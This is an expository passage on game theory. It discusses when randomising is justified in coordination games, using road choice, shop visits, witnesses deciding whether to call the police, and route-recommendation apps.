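Real drivers differ in ways that have nothing to do with traffic. The rule "take road a if you were born between January and April" also treats everyone alike, and it sends about a third of drivers to road a without anyone tossing a coin. But drivers have no shared understanding that they should choose by birthday. Even if they did, the number of early birthdays among 300 strangers would vary about as much as the number of heads in 300 tosses of a coin weighted to land heads a third of the time. Traits like this improve on random choice only when somebody knows who is on the road today and how many of them have each trait.

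Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller showed in 1990 how identical players who want to coordinate can create labels over repeated meetings. The players start with no common way to tell their roles or options apart. They randomise until they happen to coordinate, and then use what they did as a precedent.

For example, suppose two regular buyers each visit one of two shops, A and B, every week, and both shops charge 50p. Both buyers follow the rule of tossing a coin after any week in which they collided and otherwise returning to the same shop. They have an even chance of separating each week, so they collide only once on average before one settles at A and the other at B. Buyers who tossed coins for ever would collide in an average of 26 weeks a year, at a cost of 50p between them each time.

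The absence of labels therefore justifies random choice only until labels emerge from the participants' history. Labels may take weeks to emerge among 300 drivers, and they never do in a market where the participants are always new to each other. In a village with two shops whose prices stay the same, they emerge quickly, so it is hard to defend a symmetric equilibrium in which people randomise forever.

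### From a common rule to one person's choice

Even when the argument from symmetry works, it supports a rule for everyone, which is different from giving one person a reason to randomise. While the two regular buyers are still colliding, they have an even chance of separating next week if either tosses a coin, whether or not the other does too. The rule fails only if both ignore it in the same way.

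Symmetry alone also does not determine the equilibrium probability. In the example of the ten witnesses to a crime, the trouble of calling the police is a tenth as large as the benefit to each witness of having them informed. In the symmetric equilibrium, each witness calls with probability 23%, and there is a 7.7% chance that nobody calls. If all the witnesses had to call with the same probability, 40% would be best for them and would reduce that chance to 0.6%.

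An adviser who could count on obedience would recommend 40%. But a witness who expects the other nine to follow this advice knows that one of them will call with probability 99%, and does better to stay silent. The equilibrium's 23% is what remains if the advice must be the same for everyone and nobody may gain by ignoring it. (In the road game the two probabilities almost coincide, at 0.333 and 0.332, so the difference is easy to miss.)

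Somebody might reply that identical people who think clearly will all reach the same conclusion, so each should choose as if choosing for everyone. A driver who reasons this way compares an hour on road b with 40 minutes from the mixed strategy, and strictly prefers to randomise. Zollman discusses a similar problem, in which Death waits for a traveller in whichever of two cities an oracle predicts the traveller will choose. If the oracle can't predict how a coin will land, tossing one raises the traveller's chance of survival from zero to a half.

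This is a real argument for randomising, but it differs from the argument behind a Nash equilibrium, in which each player takes the others' strategies as given. It also gives a probability of 40% for the witnesses. The argument weakens once the coin has landed. A witness whose coin lands on "call" knows that her choice cannot affect the other nine coins, and she has the same reason as before to stay silent.

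An outside forecaster seems better placed to justify the equilibrium probabilities. Someone who can't tell the drivers apart should give each the same chance of being on road a, and one third is the only figure consistent with equilibrium in the large game. But this doesn't show that the drivers choose independently. If the same 100 drivers take road a every day, a forecaster who doesn't know which ones they are will still say one third for each, even though the total never varies. Likewise, if two buyers have settled into separate shops, each has a 50% chance of being at A as far as a stranger can tell, yet they never choose the same shop. The forecaster's ignorance therefore supports the individual probabilities but not the coordination friction in directed search, which comes from independence.

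Chen and colleagues suggest that route apps put the common strategy into everyday use. The driver enters an origin, a destination and a vehicle type, and the app recommends several routes with the best expected times. They write that the driver will typically choose among these at random.

If every user tosses a fair coin when the app shows both roads as equally good, their behaviour is symmetric, but it needn't be the equilibrium. With half of the traffic on road a, the trip there lasts an hour, against 30 minutes on road b. If people tend to take the first route listed, the app can correct this by listing road a first for one user in three.

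An app could also coordinate the drivers, which they can't do for themselves, because it has an account for each user and can send them different advice. If all 300 drivers use it, it can send exactly 100 of them to road a. Every driver then has a reason to follow the advice, because that split is a pure equilibrium in which anybody who switched would lose a few seconds.
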